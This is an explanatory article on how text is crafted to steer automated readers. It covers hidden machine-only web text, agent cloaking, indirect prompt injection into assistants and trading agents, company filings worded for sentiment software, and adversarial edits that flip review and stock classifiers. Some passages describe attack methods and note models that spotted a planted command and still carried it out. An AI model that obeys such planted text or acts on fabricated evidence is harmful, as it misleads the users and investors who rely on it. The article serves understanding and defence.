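# Text Written to Sway AI Readers

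## What automated readers are and how text can steer them

Text written to sway AI readers is text that someone has worded, formatted or falsified so that a program will respond in a particular way. An automated reader is any program that takes in text and produces a score, a label, a summary or an action. Such programs now grade company reports for tone, summarise web pages, screen job applications and trade shares on the news, often before any person reads the text. The people who write for them range from finance staff who choose adjectives carefully to fraudsters who make up an arrest. The practice predates chatbots, and Chen, Chen and Karray note in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) that two decades ago some websites were already showing search engines one page and visitors another.

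### Three kinds of reader

The simplest automated readers return a number or a label. A word-list program counts how many words in a document appear on its positive and negative lists, then reports the balance. Developers train a neural classifier on thousands of texts that people have already labelled, adjusting its internal weights until its labels match the ones people gave. Either type of program is called a sentiment model if it scores how positive or negative a text is.

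A large language model (LLM) continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The likely continuation is a summary if the text is a web page and a request for a summary, or a verdict if it is a manuscript and a marking scheme. Because the output can be almost anything, a writer can try to influence far more than whether a number goes up or down.

An LLM agent is a language model with the means to act, for example by browsing, buying or trading. It can be simple. The trading agent that Wang and Saxena built for *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) is about 130 lines of Python. The code sends a stock's recent prices and a set of news items to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which returns an order to buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares and the prices at which to close the position.

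### From the page to the program

When a browser requests the product page for an invented kettle called the Ostrell, the shop's server sends back headers, which are technical lines for the software, and a file of HTML, the markup language of the web. The file contains the product description, customer reviews, menus, styling rules, scripts, developers' comments to one another, a short blurb for messaging apps to display when somebody shares the link, and a block of structured data that gives search engines the price and rating. The browser displays only some of this, so the shopper sees a photograph, a price, two paragraphs and the reviews.

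A program that extracts text from a web page often fetches the file without rendering it. An extractor strips out the markup and passes the remaining text to the model. If a styling rule makes a sentence white on a white background, the extractor removes the colour along with the markup, so the model receives the sentence as ordinary text. Machine-only text is text that reaches the program but not a person viewing the page.

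*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the extraction step matters. The researchers took 100 commands to AI systems that they had found on real web pages, and had 13 language models summarise each page in four forms. The models followed the planted command in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with either HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the raw server response, including headers. The paper suggests that markup carries signs that a sentence was hidden from view, while plain text does not. Part of the gap arises because HTML and raw responses are long enough to exceed some models' input limits, and 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in errors. The snapshot is the better comparison because only 3.5% of its runs ended in errors, and the models still followed the command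 much less often than with plain text.

Much of the difference between what people and programs receive is innocent. Cloudflare, whose network delivers pages for many websites, launched a conversion service in February 2026 (*Introducing Markdown for Agents*, 2026). When a program asks a participating site for Markdown, a plain-text format with light markup, the network converts the page on the fly. According to Cloudflare's documentation, *Markdown for Agents*, the conversion drops menus, footers, scripts and styles, and keeps the page's title, description and structured data. But if the Ostrell's structured data gives a rating of 4.9 and the visible reviews average 3.1, only the program receives the higher number.

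The server can also vary the page depending on who requests it. Chen and colleagues requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites as an ordinary browser and again as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page-fetcher uses, keeping everything else identical. Of these sites, 74% sent both visitors the same page, 21% refused the self-declared agent, and 5% sent it something different. Adverts and headlines change between visits, and a simple comparison would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance. The study therefore fetched the browser's version several times and counted only differences beyond this normal variation. Content written only for agents was rare, but it is harder to catch than refusal because the person who asked the assistant a question never sees the page.

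What a model receives from an Office file can also differ from what a person sees. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, gives the example of a budget spreadsheet whose total cell stores 1,000,000 under a number format that displays thousands. A person who opens it in Excel sees $1,000, but widely used extractors ignore the format and pass 1,000,000 to the model. Across ten extractors, Li found 19 places in Office files where at least one passes on content that people cannot see, and 12 where at least one drops content that people can see. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) shows that PDFs can mislead a model even without hidden words, because an extractor that takes visible words in the wrong order can attach a figure to the wrong label.

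### Four ways to steer a reader

The seller of the Ostrell kettle has four options, and the mildest is to use favourable but true wording. Suppose the kettle boils a litre in three minutes and its lid seal wears out within a year. The page can open with the boiling time, call the design "industry-standard", and mention the seal halfway through the warranty terms. Sellers have long used such wording on people, and it also works on programs. A word-list program counts the pleasant words. The effect on language models is less mechanical, but *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, collects studies in which framing changed a model's conclusions while the task stayed the same. It also collects studies in which models made poorer use of facts in the middle of a long input than of facts at either end.

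The seller might instead target the shop's software. Suppose the shop uses a neural classifier to score reviews and demotes products whose reviews score badly. Someone who can edit a hostile review replaces one word with a near-synonym, or one letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. Shoppers still read the review as a complaint, but the classifier now labels it positive, because it learned statistical associations between spellings and labels and the edit changed the spelling enough to change the label. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

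An embedded instruction, also known as indirect prompt injection, is a command to an AI system placed in material it reads. On the Ostrell page, it could be a machine-only line with instructions for any AI assistant to recommend this kettle over its rivals. A word-list program would only count the words in that line. The command works only on a reader that can follow instructions.

A page can also contain fabricated evidence, or information injection, which is a false claim that contains no command and works when the AI reader accepts it as fact. For example, the page might state in ordinary visible text that a national laboratory tested forty kettles and ranked the Ostrell safest, when no such test took place.

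Real cases do not always fit into just one of these categories. Li's spreadsheet contains no command and arguably no false statement, yet the model gets the budget wrong. Li built five attacks based on such mismatches, without embedded instructions, and at least one worked on each of the eight chat assistants and coding agents tested.

### Why instructions and data run together

Conventional software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The fix is to send the programmer's command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. The model receives the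 developer's request, the user's question and the kettle page as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. On this view, the weakness may never go away entirely, so designers should limit the damage it can do.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that give its role, such as the user's request or the output of a tool, and train models to give the roles different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how those tags affect a model's internal activity. They trained simple detectors on that activity, using identical text in different tags so that the detectors could learn only the trace a tag leaves. Then they gave the model text whose style and tag disagreed. The internal trace mostly matched the style, so web-page text that sounded like a user's request registered as one. This confusion also predicted whether attacks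 would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

Spotting a command doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore it, either. In six of Khodayari and colleagues' runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and then carried it out.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an architecture that marks every token, from the first layer onward, as either instruction or data. Models with this design separated the two better even without special safety training. If a future version separated them perfectly, the white-on-white command on the Ostrell page would have no effect. The invented laboratory test would still work as well as before, because it is data about kettles, which is what the user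 sent the assistant to find.

Wang and Saxena make the same argument about trading. Their agent's rules amount to treating news as evidence and acting on it, so the agent is following its rules when it acts on a false report of a chief executive's arrest. They conclude that the agent can't distinguish such a report from a genuine one of the same form by its wording. It needs either its own market data or provenance, meaning checkable information about who issued the text and through which channel. This is too strong as a general claim about lies, since many fabrications contradict information a model already has on record. It seems right for breaking news, because existing records can't show whether an arrest happened overnight.

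The two kinds of attack are also becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now look like social engineering, with a plausible story that makes the command seem routine. Detecting such attacks in incoming text is then much the same problem as detecting lies.

### What an attack success rate measures

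Most of the evidence on these attacks comes as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that change the reader's output in the way the study counts as success. An ASR therefore depends heavily on how the study defines success.

In a hypothetical test, a shopping assistant answers 100 questions twice, once with the clean Ostrell page among its sources and once with a command planted on that page. It recommends the Ostrell 30 times with the clean page and 50 times with the planted command. Those 50 recommendations include 28 of the original 30 and 22 new ones. Another 10 answers switch from one rival kettle to another.

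| What counts as success | Count | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant recommends the Ostrell | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| The answer changes in any way | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| The answer changes to the Ostrell, out of the questions where it could | 22 of 70 | 31% |
| The answer changes to the Ostrell, out of all questions | 22 of 100 | 22% |

The 50% includes 28 recommendations that the kettle would have received anyway. The 34% includes answers that changed in ways that didn't help the seller, and perhaps some that would have changed without an attack, since language models' answers often vary from run to run.

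Wang and Saxena use the "changes in any way" definition. For each stock they record the agent's decision on untouched news, *d*₀, then run the agent *R* times with the planted text and compute

ASR = (number of runs in which the decision differs from *d*₀) ÷ *R*

where a decision is the action plus the number of shares. To check for random variation they also re-ran the agent 150 times with nothing planted, and the decision never changed. So the changes they count come from the text. Whether they are the changes an attacker wanted is another matter. In one set of 990 runs the decision changed 543 times, or 55%, and 474 of those changes matched the intended direction exactly, which would make the rate 48%. Most of the remainder were cases where the attacker wanted a sale and only managed to cancel a purchase, and it is a matter of taste whether to call that failure.

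The mix of attacks also affects the measured success rate. Embedded instructions had an average success rate of 13.8% against the same agent, but a quarter of the tests tried to misuse the agent's tools, and it had none. Excluding those tests, the average is 16.2%.

Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some studies give an attack one try, while others count it as successful if any of several hundred tries works. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Scoring errors can also make equal failure rates look different. In one of their examples, two systems each fail half the time, and an automatic judge scores 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so it reports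 a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

### Readers the writer did not have in mind

Writers usually aim their text at a particular kind of program. From the wording of the commands they found, Khodayari and colleagues inferred that the most common targets were data scrapers, followed by AI search, with fewer commands aimed at customer-support bots and software that screens job applicants. The text can also reach programs other than its target. Some of the commands were in the metadata that messaging and social platforms use to build link previews, where a different company's systems will pick them up.

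The Ostrell's planted line, meant for shopping assistants, would also reach search crawlers, a competitor's market-research tool and anyone gathering text to train a model. If the seller put it in the labels that describe a page to screen-reading software, a blind shopper might hear it read aloud. Similarly, a defensive notice that a site owner plants to confuse scrapers also reaches the assistant of a paying customer who wanted a summary. An attack transfers if it was made for one reader, target or setting and also works on another. A success rate measured on the intended reader does not show whether the line would transfer to these other systems.

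Li notes that a misleading file is most dangerous when one person inspects it and another acts on the model's output. Once a company adds such a file to a searchable collection, the file can affect the answers the model gives to colleagues who have never opened it.

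## Company reports worded for sentiment software

Listed companies in the United States file annual (10-K) and quarterly (10-Q) reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The facts must be true, but managers have considerable freedom in how they word them, and many investors now run the text through sentiment models. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the hedge-fund firm Man Group, received coaching to avoid words that trading algorithms might treat as negative for the company's shares. He described a "game of cat and mouse" between executives and the machines.

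*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether companies in general do the same. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the paper in 2023 after several revisions, and it remains the main evidence that companies word lawful, truthful reports with software in mind.

### Estimating who reads by machine

The study uses download logs from 2003 to June 2017 for EDGAR, the SEC's public archive of filings. If one internet address downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day, Cao and colleagues counted all its downloads that day as automated. They also counted requests labelled in the log as coming from web crawlers. For each new report, they took the logarithm of the average number of automated downloads that the company's reports from the previous four quarters received in their first week online. They used past downloads because managers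 drafting a report can only know who read the earlier ones.

Automated downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. A download does not prove that a program analysed the text, and "How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening" calls its count an upper bound on machine readership. The paper checks the measure in two ways. Among investment firms, the heaviest downloaders were Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, both hedge funds that trade by algorithm. After a company filed a report, the first trade in the profitable direction also came 13 to 22 seconds sooner for each standard deviation increase in the company's automated downloads.

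The first check is weaker than it looks, because the top twenty investment firms together made only about 2.5 million automated downloads from 2004 to 2016, compared with 165 million from all sources in 2016 alone. Some of the rest may have come from data vendors who supply investors, and some from academics or hobbyists with no money at stake. The measure probably ranks companies sensibly by how much automated downloading they attract, but it can't show how many of the downloading programs scored tone.

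### Easier files to parse

Cao and colleagues scored the format of each filing on five features: how easily a program can separate tables from text, extract numbers and identify the parts of a table; whether the filing is complete without external exhibits; and how many of its characters are standard. A 2005 filing by the restaurant chain Applebee's scored badly because it relied on more than ten external files and had no tags marking where its first table began and ended. A 2012 filing by Bank of Hawaii looks much like it in a browser but has tags for every table, row and cell.

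An increase of one standard deviation in automated downloads was associated with an increase of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in the parsing score. Other downloads, presumably by people, showed no such association. The authors consider this kind of adaptation harmless or even welcome, which seems right, since a tagged table contains the same numbers as an untagged one.

### The word list of 2011

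Tone is the more contentious part. For years, researchers had measured it with the Harvard General Inquirer, a general-purpose dictionary that marks words such as "liability" as negative, though in a company's accounts a liability is just something owed. The finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found that almost three-quarters of the dictionary's negative words were not usually negative in finance, and in 2011 they published a list made for financial documents. It became the leading word list for sentiment software, and companies could see from it which words to avoid.

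Cao and colleagues used the finance list's publication as a natural experiment. They counted the negative words from each list per 100 words of every filing. The average was 1.63 for the finance list and 4.04 for the Harvard list. They then compared companies with many and few automated downloads, before and after 2011. If companies were writing for software, those with more machine readers should have cut back on finance-list words after the list came out, without a matching fall in Harvard words. A general wish to sound cheerful would have reduced both.

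In simplified form, the equation is

negative words per 100 = β₁(*D* × *Post*) + β₂*D* + controls + company effect + year effect

where *D* is the logarithm of expected automated downloads, and *Post* is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for those up to 2010. The authors left out 2011 itself. The company effect absorbs any lasting habits of style, and the year effect absorbs changes common to all companies. That leaves β₁ to measure how much the link between machine readership and negative wording changed after the list appeared. This is a difference-in-differences design.

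| Negative words counted | β₁ | Change per 10,000 words for one standard deviation more downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Finance list | −0.050 | about 9 fewer |
| Harvard list | +0.029 | about 5 more |
| Finance list minus Harvard list | −0.079 | about 14 fewer |

With an industry effect instead of the company effect, the drop in finance-list words is about 11 per 10,000. The average filing has 163, so the authors put the reduction at roughly 5%.

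The Harvard result is informative because the Harvard count includes words that appear on both lists. Dropping a shared word lowers both counts, yet the Harvard count rose. Companies with many machine readers therefore seem to have replaced finance-list words with words that only the Harvard list treats as negative. (The paper's own sentence about this substitution has it the other way round, but the plus sign supports this reading.)

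The 5% figure probably overstates the difference between typical companies. One standard deviation of *D* is nearly a sixfold difference in downloads, and much of that variation comes from traffic growing over the years. In a supplementary table, the year and basic company characteristics explain 92% of the variation in *D*, so the typical gap between otherwise similar companies in the same year is about a quarter as large. The pattern in the data is real, but it amounts to light editing, with an implied difference of two or three words in 10,000.

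After 2011, companies with more machine readers also cut back on words that Loughran and McDonald had listed as suggesting lawsuits, uncertainty, too little confidence, or too much confidence. The drop in negative wording seems to have depended partly on companies' incentives. It was smaller in industries with a high risk of litigation, where an overly positive report can lead to a lawsuit (β₁ was −0.054, against −0.090 elsewhere). It was larger at companies about to raise money, although this second difference is significant only at the 10% level.

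### What else changed around 2011

Cao and colleagues argue that publication delays make the exact year a paper appears close to random, so the list's publication is unlikely to have coincided with some unrelated change. But Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009. Other researchers had cited it only 10 times before 2011 and 243 times by 2013, so the test is better understood as showing when the list spread than when it first became available. A chart in the study supports the 2011 timing, as the third of filings with the most automated downloads and the third with the fewest moved together until that year, then separated.

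Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC also phased in a rule requiring companies to supply their financial statements in XBRL, a format that programs can read directly. The rule could have drawn companies' attention to machine readers even if they had never heard of the word list. That would still support the broader idea that companies write for machines, but it would weaken the case that the list prompted them to start.

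The economy is a rival explanation that is harder to rule out. Among words on the finance list but not the Harvard list, those whose use fell most included "restructuring", "termination", "restatement", "misstatement" and "late". Many of these words name events, and companies recovering from the financial crisis may have had fewer such events to report. Adding controls for SEC-identified misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives barely changed β₁. But those controls don't cover ordinary restructurings, such as closing a division, even though "restructuring" had the largest drop in uses per filing. The ranking of words also compares all filings before and after 2011, so it can't show which words were cut by companies with many machine readers.

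The equation also lets the effect of automated downloads change after 2011 but holds the effects of company size, trading volume and human downloads constant. This is a weakness because companies with many automated downloads tend to be larger and more heavily traded. If large companies' lawyers became more cautious after 2011 for unrelated reasons, the result could look like an effect of automated downloads. But any such explanation would also have to account for why the use of finance-list words fell while the use of Harvard words did not. That contrast is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion.

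### BERT and the sound of a manager's voice

Because a single event is weak evidence for a general claim, Cao and colleagues looked for a second one. They used Google's 2018 release of BERT, a neural language model that takes account of word order and context. The download logs had ended by then, so they substituted the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs, and the supply of people with IT degrees in the states where its investors had their headquarters. The second measure is useful because most investors chose their headquarters long before AI mattered, and without regard to how any one company writes.

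After 2018, companies that scored higher on either measure reduced their share of negative sentences relative to other companies, as judged by a finance version of BERT. The test covers management's discussion of results, the part of the 10-K where executives explain the year in their own words. The data run from 2016 to 2019 and leave out 2018, so 2019 is the only later year. When the test also included the section describing the company's business, the result based on AI-equipped owners was significant only at the 10% level. The finance version of BERT dates from 2020, so companies could not have tested their 2019 drafts on it. These results are consistent with the 2011 finding but don't add much to it.

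The study also covered 43,462 recordings of earnings calls, in which managers present results to analysts and take questions, from 2010 to 2016. Audio software rated how positive and how excited the voices sounded. When automated downloads of a company's filings were one standard deviation higher, vocal positivity was 0.28 standard deviations higher. The link with excitement was much weaker. Accounting for whether earnings had beaten forecasts made almost no difference.

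This effect is larger than the one on word choice, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. The test has no before-and-after comparison, and it assumes that investors who download filings by machine also analyse voices by machine. An executive who trained to sound confident may just as well have done so for the human analysts on the call.

### Whether a missing word misleads

Suppose a company changes "sales declined 4%" to "sales were 4% below last year's", avoiding "declined", one of the words companies dropped most. A person learns the same thing from either sentence, but the second gets a better word-list score. Only an investor who trades on the score without looking at the sales figure is worse off. The rewording is far from fabrication, but it is still an attempt to raise a score that somebody relies on.

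In the authors' mathematical model, such attempts do move prices. A trading program receives a signal equal to the company's true value plus a slant added by management plus some noise from imperfect parsing. Managers gain from a higher share price and pay a rising cost, in reputation and legal risk, for slanting. The best slant for them is

*a* = *kV* ÷ 4*c*(*V* + *N*)

where *k* is how much they care about the share price, *c* is the cost of slanting, *V* is the uncertainty about the company's value and *N* is the parsing noise. Easier parsing lowers *N*, so the program trades more heavily on the signal and slanting pays better. On this view, a well-tagged report and a carefully worded one go together.

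But the model is based on the assumption that traders do not fully correct for the slant, which is the point in question. The study includes no direct test of whether rewording raised any company's share price. Cao and colleagues report that tone measured with the finance word list became less useful for predicting returns after 2011. Investors may have become more suspicious of managed language, or the signal may have faded because too many people were trading on it, as often happens after researchers publish a signal.

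### Writing for language models

There is little evidence that companies now adapt their reports to large language models. Nobody has published a list of words that such models score as negative, so there is no obvious equivalent of the 2011 test, but companies may not need a list. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses language models to write alternative versions of earnings calls and estimate how the changes in wording would shift analysts' expectations. According to the paper, managers could test different framings of a message in the same way.

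Most of the newer work measures whether AI helped write a text, not whether the text was written for an AI reader. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* reports that after GPT-4's release in early 2023, AI-like text became more common in the prepared remarks of earnings calls but not in managers' answers to questions. The AI-like text was more positive and less uncertain than other text. *More Than Human*, which covers calls from 2015 to 2024, also found AI-generated language more positive, but found no evidence that it helped managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used it less.

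These findings make the 2011 analysis harder to repeat on recent reports. If drafting software makes prose more positive by default, negative words will become rarer even at companies that have never considered who or what reads their filings.

A capable language model should at least not fall for the simplest trick, avoiding negative words, since it can recognise a 4% drop in sales as bad news whatever verb describes it. Keren Bar-Hava, a business-school professor, argues in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece summarised by The D&O Diary (2025) that anyone can now ask a chatbot to compare dozens of reports and pick out trends in tone, complexity and word choice. Her argument is plausible but untested. If she is right, a company that suddenly stopped using unpleasant words might draw attention to itself.

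There are also reasons to doubt that models see through managed tone. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to find a fact in a 10-K from its ability to use that fact in a judgement, and warns that standard reading tests can miss failures to use it. A model could quote the footnote about a lawsuit correctly and still give an assessment that follows the cheerful summary at the front. The framing studies in the Google DeepMind survey described earlier support this doubt, though they did not concern companies adjusting their own filings. How well current models see through managed tone in real reports remains largely unmeasured.

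Companies might also respond to AI readers by disclosing less. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, the accounting scholar Jeremy Bertomeu models investors who rely on AI that they know sometimes makes things up. These investors give less credit to borderline good news, so a company gains less by announcing it. The AI's inventions also make it harder to tell when a company has kept quiet. The model therefore predicts that companies will withhold more as investors' use of AI grows. Being good at detecting slanted wording would not help a reader with news that a company never announced.

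## Small changes to reviews, tweets and headlines that mislead classifiers

Someone who can query a classifier can keep changing words until the label flips, whereas a company that words its annual report for sentiment software has to guess how the software will score it. Much of the early research on flipping labels this way used customer reviews, which are convenient because star ratings supply the labels. In the Yelp collection, for example, one or two stars count as negative and four or five as positive.

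### Swapping words until the label flips

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, described TextFooler, a program that automates the search. Suppose a classifier gives a hostile review of the Ostrell kettle a 96% probability of being negative. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how much that probability falls:

importance of a word = *P*(negative, full review) − *P*(negative, review without the word)

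If deleting "flimsy" lowers the probability from 96% to 70%, the word's importance is 26 percentage points. Starting with the most important word, the program gathers up to 50 near-synonyms. It discards those that are a different part of speech or that, according to a separate sentence-comparison model, change the sentence's meaning too much. It then tries the rest on the classifier. If any of them flips the label, the program keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

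BERT correctly labelled 86% to 97% of the reviews in two film collections and Yelp before TextFooler altered them, and 7% to 14% afterwards. In the longer film reviews, which average 215 words, TextFooler changed about 6% of the words, or 13 per review. Most of the attack's effect comes from choosing the right words to change. When the program picked words at random in the shorter film reviews, BERT still got 68% right, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

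People mostly read the altered text the same way as the original. Human judges' labels for 100 altered film reviews matched their labels for the originals 92% of the time, and the judges rated the grammar 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. However, these edits targeted a classifier older than BERT, and misleading BERT took slightly heavier editing.

TextFooler also needs to see the classifier's confidence scores as well as its labels, and it sent BERT more than 1,100 queries for each of the longer film reviews. A shop that keeps its scores private gives an attacker much less information. Retraining BERT with altered, correctly labeled reviews added to its training data offered less protection, raising its accuracy under attack on the shorter reviews only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

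### Phrases that work on any review

TextFooler has to run a new search for each review. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a single phrase that would change the label of almost any review it was placed in front of.

Their search begins with a filler such as "the the the". A classifier represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and anyone with access to its internals can calculate how a small change to that vector would affect the output. For each position in the phrase, the program looks for the word *e′* that minimises

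(*e′* − *e*) · ∇*L*

where *e* is the vector of the current word, *L* measures how far the classifier is from giving the label the attacker wants, and ∇*L* is the gradient of *L*, averaged over a batch of reviews. It swaps in the best candidates and repeats the process until the phrase stops improving. The researchers barred words with obvious sentiment, since otherwise the program could simply put "amazing" in front of a complaint.

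Adding a three-word phrase to positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another phrase cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Finding such a phrase requires access to a model's internals, but anyone can then paste it into a review. Some phrases also worked on models they were not made for.

The trigger phrases read as nonsense. A shopper or moderator who saw three unrelated words at the start of a kettle review would probably think something had gone wrong. *Universal Adversarial Triggers (2026)* attributes the nonsense to the search, which updates each word separately. The method in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced more fluent but less effective phrases.

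### Current classifiers and fake-review detectors

Newer attacks rewrite text with language models, so the results read more naturally. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested whether a simple detector built on a language model could spot such changes. The detector missed 92% to 100% of the subtly altered texts, though it caught every crude embedded instruction. On hate-speech data, the GPT-4o version flagged untouched texts more often than altered ones, at about 21% and 1% respectively. These tests used spam and hate speech, so they are only indirect evidence about review classifiers.

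Shops also use classifiers to look for fake reviews, and a language model can write a convincing one from scratch. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor language models could tell AI-written product reviews from real ones. The paper also cites a 2022 study in which a model trained for this task did well, while people struggled, and later work suggesting that detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. Specialised detectors may learn patterns specific to particular text generators, which would explain these differing results and mean that the detectors need retraining as the generators change.

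Small edits such as paraphrasing, changes of length and deliberate mistakes also weaken detectors of AI-written text, according to *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025). Even a perfect detector would not show the shop whether a review is honest. It would flag an honest complaint about the Ostrell's lid seal if the customer had used a chatbot to tidy it up, and pass false praise that a seller wrote by hand.

### One altered word in a quote tweet

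Stock-prediction models take in many people's posts, which an outsider usually can't edit. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three such models under this constraint. Each model uses recent tweets and prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. The attacker can only add a quote tweet, a post that repeats someone else's message, on the day of the prediction. In the main test, the quote tweet copied one real tweet with one word swapped for a near-synonym, and all the original tweets stayed in the input.

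A search program chose the tweet, the word and the replacement. The researchers tried two versions of it and compared them with random changes:

| Model | Success rate, random change | Success rate, chosen change |
|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 11.8% to 16.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 14.1% to 16.4% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% to 19.7% |

The comparison shows that some of these predictions were already fragile. Careful choice raised the success rate by between 4.6 and 12.3 percentage points, and allowing more tweets or words raised it only a little. The rates cover only cases where the model would otherwise have been right. A real attacker couldn't know in advance which cases those were, and flipping a wrong prediction would help the investor.

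Xie and colleagues then simulated an investor with $10,000 who buys the stocks that Stocknet predicts will rise and sells them a day later. After about two years, the investor had 75% of the money left without the attack and 43% with it. The extra loss of $3,200 is large, but the strategy lost money even without the attack, so we can't infer much from it about how much the attack would cost a firm with a profitable system.

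Dakuo Wang, one of the authors, says in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* that a manipulator doesn't need "access to an investor's model or data". The experiment doesn't establish this, because both versions of the search use the target model's own gradients. Readers would also notice some altered tweets. In the paper's main example, a tweet about the mining company BHP, the replacement verb creates a phrase that no fluent English speaker would write.

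### One day of altered headlines

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) assumes an attacker with less knowledge but more access. The attacker knows that the trading system uses headlines and trades a particular stock, but not how it works inside. They can alter every headline about that company on one day, as a rogue editor or someone who intercepts the news feed might.

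The researchers built a system that trades ten large American stocks. It matches each headline to a company, scores the headline's sentiment from −1 to 1, and combines the scores with a price forecast from a separate neural network. The main version uses FinBERT, a form of BERT trained on financial text. In a simulation covering 14 months from February 2024, it returned 19.22%, compared with 7.9% for a version that used only prices.

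They tested two invisible changes. One replaces letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters. The other adds a short phrase about losses and layoffs, with a styling rule that hides it in a browser.

The letter swap misled the system on 99.1% of headlines but barely affected the sentiment scores. It broke the matching step, so the system ignored both good and bad news about the company. (The paper attributes this step to FinBERT too, which is puzzling because FinBERT outputs only sentiment labels.) The hidden phrase did change the scores, flipping 65.6% of them between positive and negative (67% in the paper's introduction). The flip rate understates the effect, because a headline that was already negative could become more negative without flipping. In a sense, FinBERT scored the text correctly, since the words it received were bad news. The error came earlier, when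 the system passed on text that readers of the headline could not see.

The paper's summary counts nine language models, but its tables list ten. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Headlines matched to the right company, before and after the letter swap | Scores flipped by the hidden phrase |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% → 88.4% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% → 50.0% | 43% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% → 46.4% | 86% |
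| FinGPT | 93.2% → 12.8% | 84% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% → 0.9% | 66% |

The general-purpose models here date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI's o3 often recognised the Cyrillic letters and read the name correctly anyway. The more expensive o3 Pro did much worse, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more robust. The hidden phrase also made several models, including o3, more confident in their scores, so a check that flags low-confidence scores would miss many of these errors.

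### How one day lowers a 14-month return

Rizvani and colleagues altered one stock's headlines on one day, ran the simulation to the end, and compared the final return with that of a run without the attack. They repeated this for each stock and each day with news. The letter swap lowered the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and the hidden phrase by 3.18. The worst case for both was an attack on Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, which lowered the return by 17.7 points. The paper's summary calls these annual returns, but they are totals for 14 months, so 3.67 points is about 3.1 a year if spread evenly.

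One day can matter for this long because its effect carries over in two ways. The first is through a seven-day average of sentiment, which limits the effect of any single headline. On 1 August 2024, the hidden phrase moved the average score of nine headlines about the chipmaker Nvidia from about 0.50 to −0.89. This lowered the seven-day average by about 0.20 for seven days. If the combined signal was near the threshold for buying or selling, that could change a trade.

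An attack also affects later trades by changing the system's cash and holdings. A missed purchase leaves money for something else, so the system starts the next day's trades with a different portfolio. Any profit or loss on those trades changes how much it can invest later. An attack in the first weeks of the simulation, such as the one on Tesla, leaves more than a year for the two runs to diverge.

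Drift can also raise the victim's return. When the letter swap targeted Nvidia on 29 February 2024, a day after the worst case, the final return rose by 4.58 points. This makes the average loss harder to interpret. Adding news to the system raised its return by 11.3 points over the whole period, and the average letter-swap attack wiped out about a third of that gain by removing one company's headlines for one day. A typical day's headlines about one company are unlikely to have contained that much useful information.

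The study compares each attacked run with a single undisturbed run, which may have been lucky. If it was, almost any early disturbance would tend to lower the return, including a harmless one. Testing random edits like those Xie and colleagues used would help to show how much of the loss came from the attack and how much from the clean run's luck. The finding that invisible edits change trades is solid, but the average loss is much less certain.

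The losses would also be hard to spot, because the system still made more than 15% after the average attack and its owner would have no run without the attack to compare it with. Of the 27 finance professionals the researchers surveyed, 24 considered it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a bad trade. But 16 said data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news they use, and the researchers think tampering inside a provider is unlikely. A successful attacker would more likely have to alter the headline before it reached the provider, or target a firm that collects its own news from the web.

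### Reversed meanings that leave the score unchanged

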